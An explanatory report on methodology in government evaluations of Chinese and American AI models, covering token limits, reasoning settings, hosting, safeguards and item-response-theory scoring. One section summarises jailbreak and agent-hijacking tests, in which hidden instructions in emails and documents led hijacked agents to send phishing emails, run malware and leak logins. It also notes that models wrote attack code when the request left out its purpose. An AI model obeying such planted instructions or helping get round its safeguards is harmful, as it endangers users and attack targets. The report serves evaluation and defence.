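The strongest American models had the same token limit as K3 but less room to improve under a higher one. They averaged 28.5 steps out of 32, so they could have gained at most 3.5 more, whereas K3 could have gained up to 15. Raising the limit could therefore narrow the gap much more than it could widen it.

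The token limit is a less likely explanation for K3's result on ExploitBench. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. In its GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, CAISI had limited the number of messages on this benchmark. If the institutes kept that rule for K3, the text it re-read did not count toward its limit. Token counting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between K3 and the American models, though it may explain part of the difference on the simulated network.

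AISI has tested a higher token limit in a different comparison. It first matched GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It then ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that the lower limit did not distort those matches. It does not settle the dispute over K3, because the test did not include K3 or "The Last Ones", where runs are much longer.

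AISI could make it much clearer whether the token limit affected K3's result by publishing a curve of K3's performance against tokens used. If the curve is flat near 100 million tokens, the limit probably mattered little. If it is still rising steeply, AISI could let a few runs continue to 200 million. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, so a small extra test should be affordable.

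### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before each reply. In its May table, CAISI lists GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro at "max". McFadyen and colleagues used "high" for OpenAI's models and "xhigh" for Anthropic's, and limited the reasoning in each reply to 16,000 tokens.

Developers choose these labels themselves, and there is no common scale. Two models at "max" may write very different amounts of reasoning, and one developer's "high" may exceed another's "xhigh". An evaluator who uses the same label for several models may also get a setting they didn't intend. According to Interfaze, which reproduces Z.ai's instructions, GLM-5.3 accepts only "low", "high" and "max", and runs at "max" if the evaluator requests any other level, such as "medium".

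Choosing each model's highest reasoning-effort setting is reasonable when the aim is to find out what the models can do, but it doesn't give them equal amounts of computation. The number of reasoning tokens each model generated would be more informative than the name of the setting.

The highest reasoning setting can also lower a model's score when tokens are capped. CAISI's rule counts output tokens in full, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens before each action would exhaust the 1-million-token budget in fewer than 50 turns, and the SWE-bench Verified budget in fewer than 25. At a lower setting, it might think less carefully but have enough tokens to finish. Even without a cap, more reasoning doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues chose 16,000 tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that level.

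### Averages and best attempts

AISI gives models five attempts at each short hacking task and reports the average success rate. Extra attempts make that average more precise but don't tend to raise it. An evaluator who instead counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds will get a higher score, and more attempts will raise it further.

Researchers call this second measure *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that finishes "The Last Ones" in 10% of its attempts would have a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten, and a model that finishes in 70% of its attempts would have an almost 100% chance. Allowing ten attempts would therefore narrow the gap between the two models from 60 percentage points to 35.

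The best of several attempts is a realistic measure of the risk from an attacker, who can usually see whether an attempt has worked and may need only one success. The average across attempts is a better guide for medical questions, unless there is a reliable way to pick the best answer, because someone who asks the same question ten times generally can't tell which answer is right.

Several attempts also use more tokens than one, which can make a comparison unfair. McFadyen and colleagues removed this advantage by dividing the same total token budget among ten shorter attempts. The success rate still rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Scoring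 models on their best attempt may therefore narrow the gap between a leading model and an older or weaker one.

Letting a model submit more than one answer within a run has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9.3 points when the software only acknowledged each answer, and 25.2 points when it indicated whether the answer was correct. AISI also told models in its hacking tests whether they had completed the task. Inspect's ReAct agent accepts only one submission by default, so two institutes using the same agent and token limit could get different scores if one allowed more submissions.

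Taking the best of several results also rewards luck. A single run tends to underestimate a model's ability, while the maximum of several noisy runs overestimates it. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for both errors. Using the maximum helps a model with erratic results more than a steady model with the same average.

For PortBench, CAISI reports the "maximum percentage" of hidden test cases that a model's program passed. CAISI does not explain whether this means the best of several attempts or the best version of the program within one attempt. If it means the best of several attempts, the score depends on the number of attempts, which CAISI doesn't give.

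## The tested version of a model, its hosting and its safeguards

Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 twice on ExploitBench for its October report. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16 the first time, well behind GLM-5.2, and 8.34 the second time, well ahead of it. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute had changed three settings between the runs, all affecting how the test software handled the model's reasoning.

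A model's name doesn't fully describe what an evaluator tested. It can cover several versions of the parameters, like the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The same parameters can also run on different servers, at different numerical precision, and with or without filters.

### Downloaded weights and cloud services

For its July report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own servers, but it used the American models through cloud services. Running the weights itself ensures that nobody can change the model during the test. But CAISI also has to do work that a closed model's developer does for its customers, such as choosing the serving software and putting each conversation into the exact format the model learned in training. Mistakes in this work usually lower a model's score, so any that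 CAISI fails to notice will tend to make the open-weight models look less capable than they are.

CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, or through other companies that host their models, may give different results. UK AISI and CAISI had to test a hosted version of Kimi K3 because its weights had not been released yet.

### Quantisation

CAISI also had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2's weights. The FP16 version stores each parameter in 16 bits and the FP8 version in 8, which halves the memory the parameters need. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so converting the weights to FP8 involves rounding. The rounding may have no noticeable effect on the model's answers or may make them worse, depending on the model and the quality of the conversion.

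CAISI ran the FP8 version because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to its users. It cites a page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, as evidence. The choice makes sense for readers who want to know about the model most customers get. It fits less well with CAISI's stated aim of measuring maximal capabilities, because a company or an attacker with enough hardware can run the FP16 version. CAISI doesn't state what precision the American models ran at.

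### The same weights on different servers

Moonshot AI began to look into hosting after users of Kimi K2 Thinking reported odd benchmark scores. The company explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many of these cases came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Moonshot also noticed a large difference on one benchmark between its own service and another company's. After testing various hosts, it concluded that such differences were "widespread".

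Moonshot AI has published figures on how its model's tool calls differ between hosts. Its verification tool sends the same conversations to each host, then compares when the model calls a tool, and what the call contains, with the results from Moonshot's own service (EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). In results from 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking called a tool 1,958 times on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 times on its Turbo service and 1,703 times at Fireworks, a hosting company (Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*). All of these calls were in the correct format.

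The model therefore made 13% fewer calls at Fireworks than on Moonshot's standard service, while Moonshot's two services differed by only about 1%. Someone who checked only the format of the calls would have found nothing wrong. These figures don't show that the model solved fewer tasks at Fireworks, but an agent that often fails to call a tool when it needs one will probably finish fewer tasks. Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it has an interest in pointing out its competitors' faults.

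Evaluators who host a model themselves avoid other companies' hosting errors but can still set the model up incorrectly. vLLM is a program for serving models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2 call tools as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's service. Its main advice is to use copies of the model with an updated chat template, the file that turns a conversation and a list of tools into the format the model expects. An evaluator who downloaded Kimi K2 before the update could therefore get different results from one who downloaded it afterwards, even though the parameters are the same.

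The recommended settings can also depend on how a model is used. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model on Hugging Face, recommends turning on a setting for chat use, which clears the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The setting is off by default, so someone who follows this advice runs the model differently from an evaluator who keeps the default.

### What a reproduction check can miss

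CAISI checked its hosting of V4 Pro by reproducing just one of the developer's scores, on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it added a second test, AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition. A match with the developer's scores is good evidence that the weights loaded correctly and the main settings are right. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also used the check to verify that quantisation had not significantly reduced performance.

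Adding AIME improved the check. Moonshot uses the 2025 edition of the same competition to test hosts because the long answers it requires can reveal damage from quantisation and faults in how the server stores earlier text, both of which short tests can miss.

The check is still fairly coarse. CAISI doesn't say how close the scores had to be, or give its own AIME result. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a small loss of quality would be hard to tell from chance. Moonshot reduces this problem by averaging 32 runs.

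A bigger weakness is that neither test has the model work as an agent. If a hosting fault spoiled 1% of a model's replies, it would lower the score on a test with one reply per question by about one percentage point at most. But if every spoiled reply ended an agent's run, only 67% of 40-turn runs and 5% of 300-turn runs would finish. Agents can often recover from a bad reply, so the real loss would be smaller, but it could still be far larger than the loss on GPQA-Diamond.

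The Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 had such a fault. In the first run, the model never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for any attack code it had written on those tasks. The records contained its reasoning for only 6.4% of its exchanges. The institute then changed the software to send earlier reasoning back to the model, add the reasoning it received to the conversation, and state explicitly that reasoning was switched on. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181. The institute could not tell which of the three changes mattered most.

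GLM-5.3 might well have passed a GPQA-Diamond check before these changes, because a model that answers a single question has no earlier reasoning to lose. Comparing its score on an agent test with the developer's would have exposed the fault. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the institute's second result.

The institute looked for a fault because GLM-5.3's first score, 0.61, was surprisingly low. It was far below even the older model's 2.80, and there had already been reports that GLM-5.3 was good at writing attack code. If the fault had lowered the score by only a third, the result would have looked believable and the institute might have published it.

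The changes raised GLM-5.2's score much less, from 2.80 to 3.37. The new score is 21.0% of the maximum, close to CAISI's 21.4% in July, which suggests that CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did not have this fault. The institute apparently did not retest Opus 4.8, since the model's score of 5.22 is the same as in a report from early October. GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 therefore comes from comparing a corrected set-up with an older one.

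CAISI could add a short agent test to its checks, which would take little computing time. Moonshot's full set of checks, which includes a tool-calling test and SWE-Bench, takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each.

### Safeguards off for ability, on for safety

CAISI tested two configurations of the American models for its report on GLM-5.2.

| Models | Ability tests | Security and misuse tests |
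|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | System-level safeguards off | System-level safeguards on, as in the public versions |
| GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models | Downloaded weights, no safeguards added | Downloaded weights, no safeguards added |

All the models kept the refusals that their developers had trained into them.

Switching the filters off makes sense for measuring ability. If a filter blocks a hacking task, the model scores zero on it, and a reader could mistake the block for a lack of skill. Someone who later finds a way around the filter could also use that skill. CAISI needed the filters on for the misuse tests because it wanted to know what help a member of the public could get.

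CAISI measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability without its filters and its resistance to misuse with them. Each setting suits the question being tested, but the results for an American model like this one then describe two different systems, and no customer can buy a version with both properties. The public version may do worse on hacking tasks, including legitimate ones, because its filters can block them. Both sets of results for GLM-5.2 come from the same system, which anyone can download.

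CAISI's ability scores therefore reflect the underlying models more than the products on sale. The difference is probably small in mathematics, since the filters target dangerous requests, but it could be substantial in cyber. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test and 32.6% in the Japanese one, although the two institutes' results for GLM-5.2 were nearly identical. The Japanese institute may have used the public version of Opus 4.8, with filters that blocked some of the work. But 日本時事新聞 does not say which version the institute used, and chance or a difference in the software could also explain a gap of that size.

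Refusals learned in training can also lower a model's ability score. They probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench result, because the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used in its misuse tests. CAISI doesn't report how often the American models refused during the ability tests.

### The 2025 jailbreak and hijacking results

Differences in safeguards matter most when evaluators compare how easily people can misuse models. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included two such comparisons. One covered *jailbreaks*, which are wordings that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. NIST reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

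The other was about *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. NIST's announcement doesn't give the rates behind this ratio. They could be 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%, and the first pair would be much less alarming.

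The announcement also doesn't say whether the American models had filters around them. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. This could be true of the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but not of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI must have used those three through a service, which may have had its own protections.

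If it did, the comparison is still fair for a company choosing between running DeepSeek's weights itself and paying for an American service, because the weights come without filters. It is less relevant to people who use DeepSeek's own service, which may also have filters. It is weakest as evidence that American developers are better at training models to refuse, because filters could account for some of the refusals.

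Results for gpt-oss alone would help separate the two explanations, since a downloaded copy has no safeguards beyond the refusals it learned in training. TechRepublic reports that, under public jailbreaks, the American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100%. If the American range includes gpt-oss running without added filters, training alone was enough to produce most of the gap.

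### GLM-5.2's mixed results

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also suggest that a lack of filters does not fully explain DeepSeek's poor results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without added safeguards, and the model still refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests in a private test, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. That jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed, so an attacker would often have gained nothing from it. The requests and jailbreaks may differ from those used in 2025, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the result shows that an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks through training alone.

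GLM-5.2 did well on hijacking too, as none of the attacks CAISI used succeeded against it. CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of four malicious goals and three routes (emails, calendar events and documents). To avoid picking an attack that had succeeded by chance, it made the choice on one set of examples and measured success on another.

CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models. This second test covered only one goal and one route, with five runs per model, so it is weaker evidence of a general difference. The American models also had their system-level safeguards on, which may have helped them.

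The results were worse when a request did not sound malicious. All 30 cyber requests stated a harmful or unauthorized purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. ExploitBench tasks don't state such a purpose, and GLM-5.2 worked on all ten without refusing. An attacker could therefore get its help writing attack code without a jailbreak, simply by leaving out the purpose. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting this kind of work.

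GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily a model answers, not how useful it would be to someone planning harm. CAISI left on any filters that developers had configured specifically for such subjects, so some of the American models may have been tested with them. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models may therefore come from filters, training or both.

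Even when an open-weight model does well on tests of this kind, its safeguards give limited protection against misuse, because people who run the weights themselves can remove the trained-in refusals. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because they cover only prompting.

Z.ai added more safeguards to its next model, GLM-5.3. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons. A downloaded copy would keep the safety training, but it would have screening and monitoring only if its host added them.

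Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Its comparison also has the same problem as CAISI's if the Claude models had filters and GLM-5.3 did not. In that case, it would fairly show what an attacker can get from each model, but not how much of the difference comes from training.

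## How item response theory turns many scores into one number

CAISI's overall scores, such as 1,260 points for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, describe a model's odds of solving a task and are not averages of percentages. CAISI calls them "IRT-Estimated Elo", after item response theory and the Elo ratings of chess players.

### The one-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. In the version CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

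p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. This is the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, also called the Rasch model. It describes each task with one parameter, its difficulty.

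Software estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A task's estimated difficulty falls if a weak model solves it along with strong ones, and a model's estimated ability rises if it solves tasks that most other models fail.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. Only differences between scores have a meaning, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes nothing. The formula gives these chances for tasks of three difficulties:

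| Task difficulty | GPT-5.5 (1,260) | Opus 4.6 (999) | V4 Pro (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% | 24% |
| 1,600 | 12% | 3% | 1% |

GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's in every row, but the gap in percentage points is about 8, 58 and 11.

In the fit, CAISI weighted fields equally, and benchmarks equally within each field. Otherwise, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would influence the result far more than one with 30. This weighting makes individual tasks count unequally. On the nine benchmarks in the May table, one OTIS-AIME problem has about three times the weight of one hacking puzzle from CTF-Archive-Diamond.

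These weights matter just as much under the 1PL model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, names the "sufficiency of sum scores" as one reason for the Rasch model's special status, meaning that an AI model's total score contains all the information in the data about its ability. If two AI models took the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted total always gets the higher ability estimate. The 1PL model changes the distances between such models but never their order, so the overall score depends on the benchmark mix just as a weighted average does.

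### Comparing models that took different tests

IRT handles missing results better than averaging does, as CAISI's table shows. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems. Its average over the other four fields is 65.3%, which is higher than V4 Pro's five-field average of 63.1%, but only because V4 Pro's average includes ARC-AGI-2, a hard test. On the four fields where both models have scores, V4 Pro leads by 67.3% to 65.3%. The 1PL fit accounts for the difficulty of the missing tasks, and it put V4 Pro ahead by 51 points.

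*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) found in simulations that simple averages produce substantially misleading rankings when not every system takes every test and the tests also differ a lot in difficulty. Both conditions are normal when evaluators compare models over several years.

CAISI fitted 16 benchmarks and 35 models together in May, and 15 benchmarks and 35 models in July. The July benchmarks were the nine in the main table and six older ones: Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. A 2024 model and a 2026 model may have no test in common, but the fit can still compare them if other models have scores on both the old and new tests, because those scores show how much harder the new tasks are.

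The quality of the link depends on the models that form it. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that gaps in AI benchmark data are "missing-by-design", because a model's capability is related to which tests it takes. Estimates of difficulty therefore rely mostly on weak models for old benchmarks and mostly on strong models for new ones.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured how far such links can be trusted. When METR revised its collection of software tasks, seven models in Costa's sample had results on both versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the revision stretched the scale. With six or seven shared models, an analyst can reliably detect a distortion only if it is about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models.

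Costa praises CAISI for combining IRT with fixed scaffolds, token budgets and cost measurement. But CAISI doesn't publish how many of its 35 models were tested on both old and new benchmarks. The 1PL model assumes that the scale never stretches, so any stretching would distort the chart of progress over time without warning.

### Fourteen times the odds

GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro differ by 460 points. Since 400 points mean ten times the odds, 460 points mean 10^(460/400), or about 14 times the odds on any given task. The published percentages seem to give a much smaller advantage:

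| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4 Pro's |
|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 5.2 |
| PortBench | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 1.0 |

OTIS-AIME is missing because GPT-5.5 scored 100% there, which makes its odds infinite. None of the other eight ratios comes near 14.

This need not be an error. Suppose a benchmark has one easy task (difficulty −3) and one hard task (difficulty 4). A weaker model has ability 0 and a stronger one has ability 2.65, the same gap in θ as between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

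| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.3% | 99.6% | 14 |
| Hard | 1.8% | 20.6% | 14 |
| Average | 48.5% | 60.1% | 1.6 |

The stronger model's odds of success are 14 times the weaker model's on each task, but only 1.6 times as high when calculated from their average scores. Both models nearly always solve the easy task and usually fail the hard one, so their scores can differ only slightly. A benchmark with tasks whose difficulty matched their abilities would show a much larger gap. The more widely the difficulties are spread, the more the average understates the stronger model's advantage on individual tasks.

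Low ratios in the table are therefore compatible with CAISI's fit but don't confirm it. Someone with the results for individual tasks could check the fit fairly easily. If the 1PL model is right, the tasks that only one of the two AI models solved should split about 14 to 1 in favour of GPT-5.5, regardless of difficulty.

On SWE-Bench Verified, where the gap is seven points, that split would mean that GPT-5.5 alone solved about 7.5% of the tasks and V4 Pro alone solved about 0.5%, which is two or three tasks. On PUMaC, where the scores are equal, the two models would have to fail almost exactly the same problems.

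The PUMaC prediction is believable, since every model may fail one or two of the problems. Two or three tasks seems very few for SWE-Bench Verified, because chance and set-up alone can produce more disagreement than that, as they did when Opus 4.5 ran in two scaffolds on CORE-Bench. GPT-5.5's real advantage may well be smaller than 14 to 1 on software repairs and larger on some other tests, which would make CAISI's figure a compromise between them.

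Settling this would take task-level data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for publishing such data, which show whether individual questions work as intended and whether a benchmark measures one thing or several. For this check, CAISI could publish just four counts per benchmark for each pair of models: tasks both solved, tasks neither solved, tasks only the first solved, and tasks only the second solved. These counts would not reveal any tasks, so CAISI could publish them even for PortBench.

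### One ability for every kind of task

The 1PL model assumes that a single number describes an AI model's ability on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds of success should be about three times V4 Pro's on every task, including mathematics problems. Yet V4 Pro led in mathematics, and on OTIS-AIME its odds of success were almost three times those of Opus 4.6.

A wide spread of difficulties can shrink a gap but cannot reverse it. Chance might explain a reversal on 30 problems, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggests a better explanation. The study placed many models on one scale and looked at where the scale's predictions failed. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper also cites an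 analysis by Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data and used the name "Claudiness" for its pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Opus 4.6 is a Claude model, and its results against V4 Pro fit that pattern.

A single number can still be a fair summary. Ho and colleagues report that their scale accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But a single number works much less well for some subjects, such as safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight benchmarks of refusals, truthfulness and related behaviour. One factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Safety tests involve trade-offs that ability tests mostly lack, since a model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to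 refuse more harmless ones.

In July, CAISI moved towards estimating abilities separately by fitting a second IRT model to the cyber benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in the overall fit and Opus 4.6 in the cyber fit. The cyber fit gives readers interested in hacking a more relevant number, though it depends on fewer tests.

Statisticians can also keep the single scale and add a term for how well each task suits each model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places models and tasks on a two-dimensional map as well as on the usual scale. A model is more likely to succeed on tasks near it on the map than its overall ability implies. Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths, and the map shows which groups of tasks each one is good at.

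### Tasks that separate models equally well

The 1PL model also assumes that every task distinguishes strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter (2PL) model drops this assumption by giving each task a *discrimination*, a:

p = σ(a(θ − δ))

For two models 2.65 units apart, the odds ratio is about 4 on a task with a discrimination of 0.5 and about 200 on one with a discrimination of 2. Under the 1PL model, the odds ratio is 14 for every task.

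Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold among the questions in each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), discriminations ran from 0.27 to 8.11, and the 2PL model fitted better than the simpler model even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But their ability estimates correlated at 0.977, so the two models ranked the AI systems almost identically.

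The ranking changed more on an ability test than in these two safety studies. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted a 2PL model to 29 AI models' answers to part of Humanity's Last Exam, one of CAISI's older benchmarks. The rank correlation between the AI models' estimated abilities and their percentages of correct answers was 0.857. A 1PL fit would have ranked AI models that answered the same questions in the same order as their percentages.

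The 2PL model can change the order because it gives more weight to tasks with high discrimination. If CAISI adopted it, each task's weight would depend partly on the data. Nearly saturated mathematics problems might lose influence, and hacking tasks might gain it. The result would still not be neutral, because the estimated discriminations depend on which models CAISI included.

With only 35 models, CAISI has good reason to avoid the extra parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted a 2PL model to each. The 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another, so most of their apparent discrimination was due to chance. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

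In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions, based on six well-known benchmarks. They warn that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are skewed or clustered. CAISI's set of models is small, and the abilities in a set chosen to track two countries' leading models could easily be clustered.

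Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, also chose the 1PL model, for a scale built on only nine AI models. They chose it for *specific objectivity*, which means that when the 1PL model holds, the tasks' relative difficulties are the same whichever suitable group of AI models takes them. This property is useful for adding new AI models to an old scale, and richer item response models weaken it.

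The 1PL model also does not account for guessing on multiple-choice tests. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so an AI model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, but under the 1PL model its predicted chance of a correct answer falls to zero on a hard enough question. A three-parameter (3PL) model allows for guessing. Leaving out guessing hardly affects the estimates for GPT-5.5 or V4 Pro, which both score 90% or more, but it could overstate the ability of the weaker models at the start of CAISI's chart.

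CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance", but it gives no figures for that performance. In May it promised a fuller account of the method "in the near future". Its July report added some details, such as the separate cyber fit, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 only refers readers to earlier reports. Comparing 1PL with the alternatives would take very little computing time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 159 fits of 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models, each with about 100 language models, took less than an hour in total on one processor.

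### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which critics of CAISI's evaluation have used as a second opinion, comes from a related method. The main difference is that Epoch AI uses one score per benchmark instead of results on single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

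The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The slope in Epoch AI's model serves largely the same purpose as CAISI's task difficulties, although Epoch AI's looks like a 2PL model and CAISI's looks like a simpler one. Ho and colleagues, who developed Epoch AI's method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explain that the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. In the two-task example, the wide spread in difficulty cut the odds ratio from 14 to 1.6. Epoch AI would give such a benchmark a shallow slope.

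| | CAISI's overall score | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Results on single tasks | One score per benchmark |
| What the fit estimates | Ability, task difficulty | Ability, benchmark difficulty, slope and noise |
| Weights | Equal for each field, then for each benchmark in it | No equal weighting by field |
| Scale | 400 points for ten times the odds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |
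| Published interval | 95% | 90% |

Using whole-benchmark scores lets Epoch AI include far more results, because most evaluators don't publish more detailed data. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many of the scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models in different scaffolds. CAISI's data cover a narrower range but are more uniform.

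Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would count a benchmark twice if someone split it into two similar halves. CAISI's weighting has a milder form of this flaw. Splitting SWE-Bench Verified in two would raise its share of the software field from a half to two-thirds, but software would still make up a fifth of the total.

The width of a published interval depends partly on its confidence level. A 90% interval is about a sixth narrower than a 95% one for the same uncertainty. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to set its scale, so those two models have no interval. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

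### Scores estimated from part of a test

V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly a prediction, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used IRT to impute (estimate) the results of the rest. The usual procedure is to estimate the model's ability from the tasks it attempted, calculate its chance of solving each of the others, and average the results.

Testing a model on only some of a benchmark's questions is a reasonable way to save money. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their IRT models to results from three-quarters of the language models, then predicted the full scores of the rest from their answers to a few questions. Choosing questions by their statistical properties gave smaller errors than choosing them at random. On several benchmarks, about ten questions were enough when each was chosen based on the model's previous answers. However, these were single questions about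 safety, and results on hacking tasks that take many steps may be harder to predict.

CAISI doesn't say how many tasks V4 Pro attempted, how it selected them or which ability estimate it used for the prediction. The choice of estimate could matter because one based on all five fields would include V4 Pro's strong mathematics and might make its hacking score too high. An estimate based only on hacking tasks would avoid this but be less precise. The July table gives a standard error for every score except this one.

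The overall score does not have to depend on the imputed figure, because the 1PL fit can use only the tasks a model attempted, as it presumably did for GPT-5.4 mini and ARC-AGI-2. Brand's objection to the "extrapolated" score is therefore stronger against the 32% in the table than against the 800 points, unless CAISI included the imputed results in the fit.

V4 Pro may also have been tested on only part of SWE-Bench Verified, which has 489 tasks in CAISI's version. Its standard error there is 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 or less for the four other models in the July table. The usual formula gives 2.8 points for 250 tasks, and V4 Pro's score of 73.6% is exactly 184 successes out of 250.

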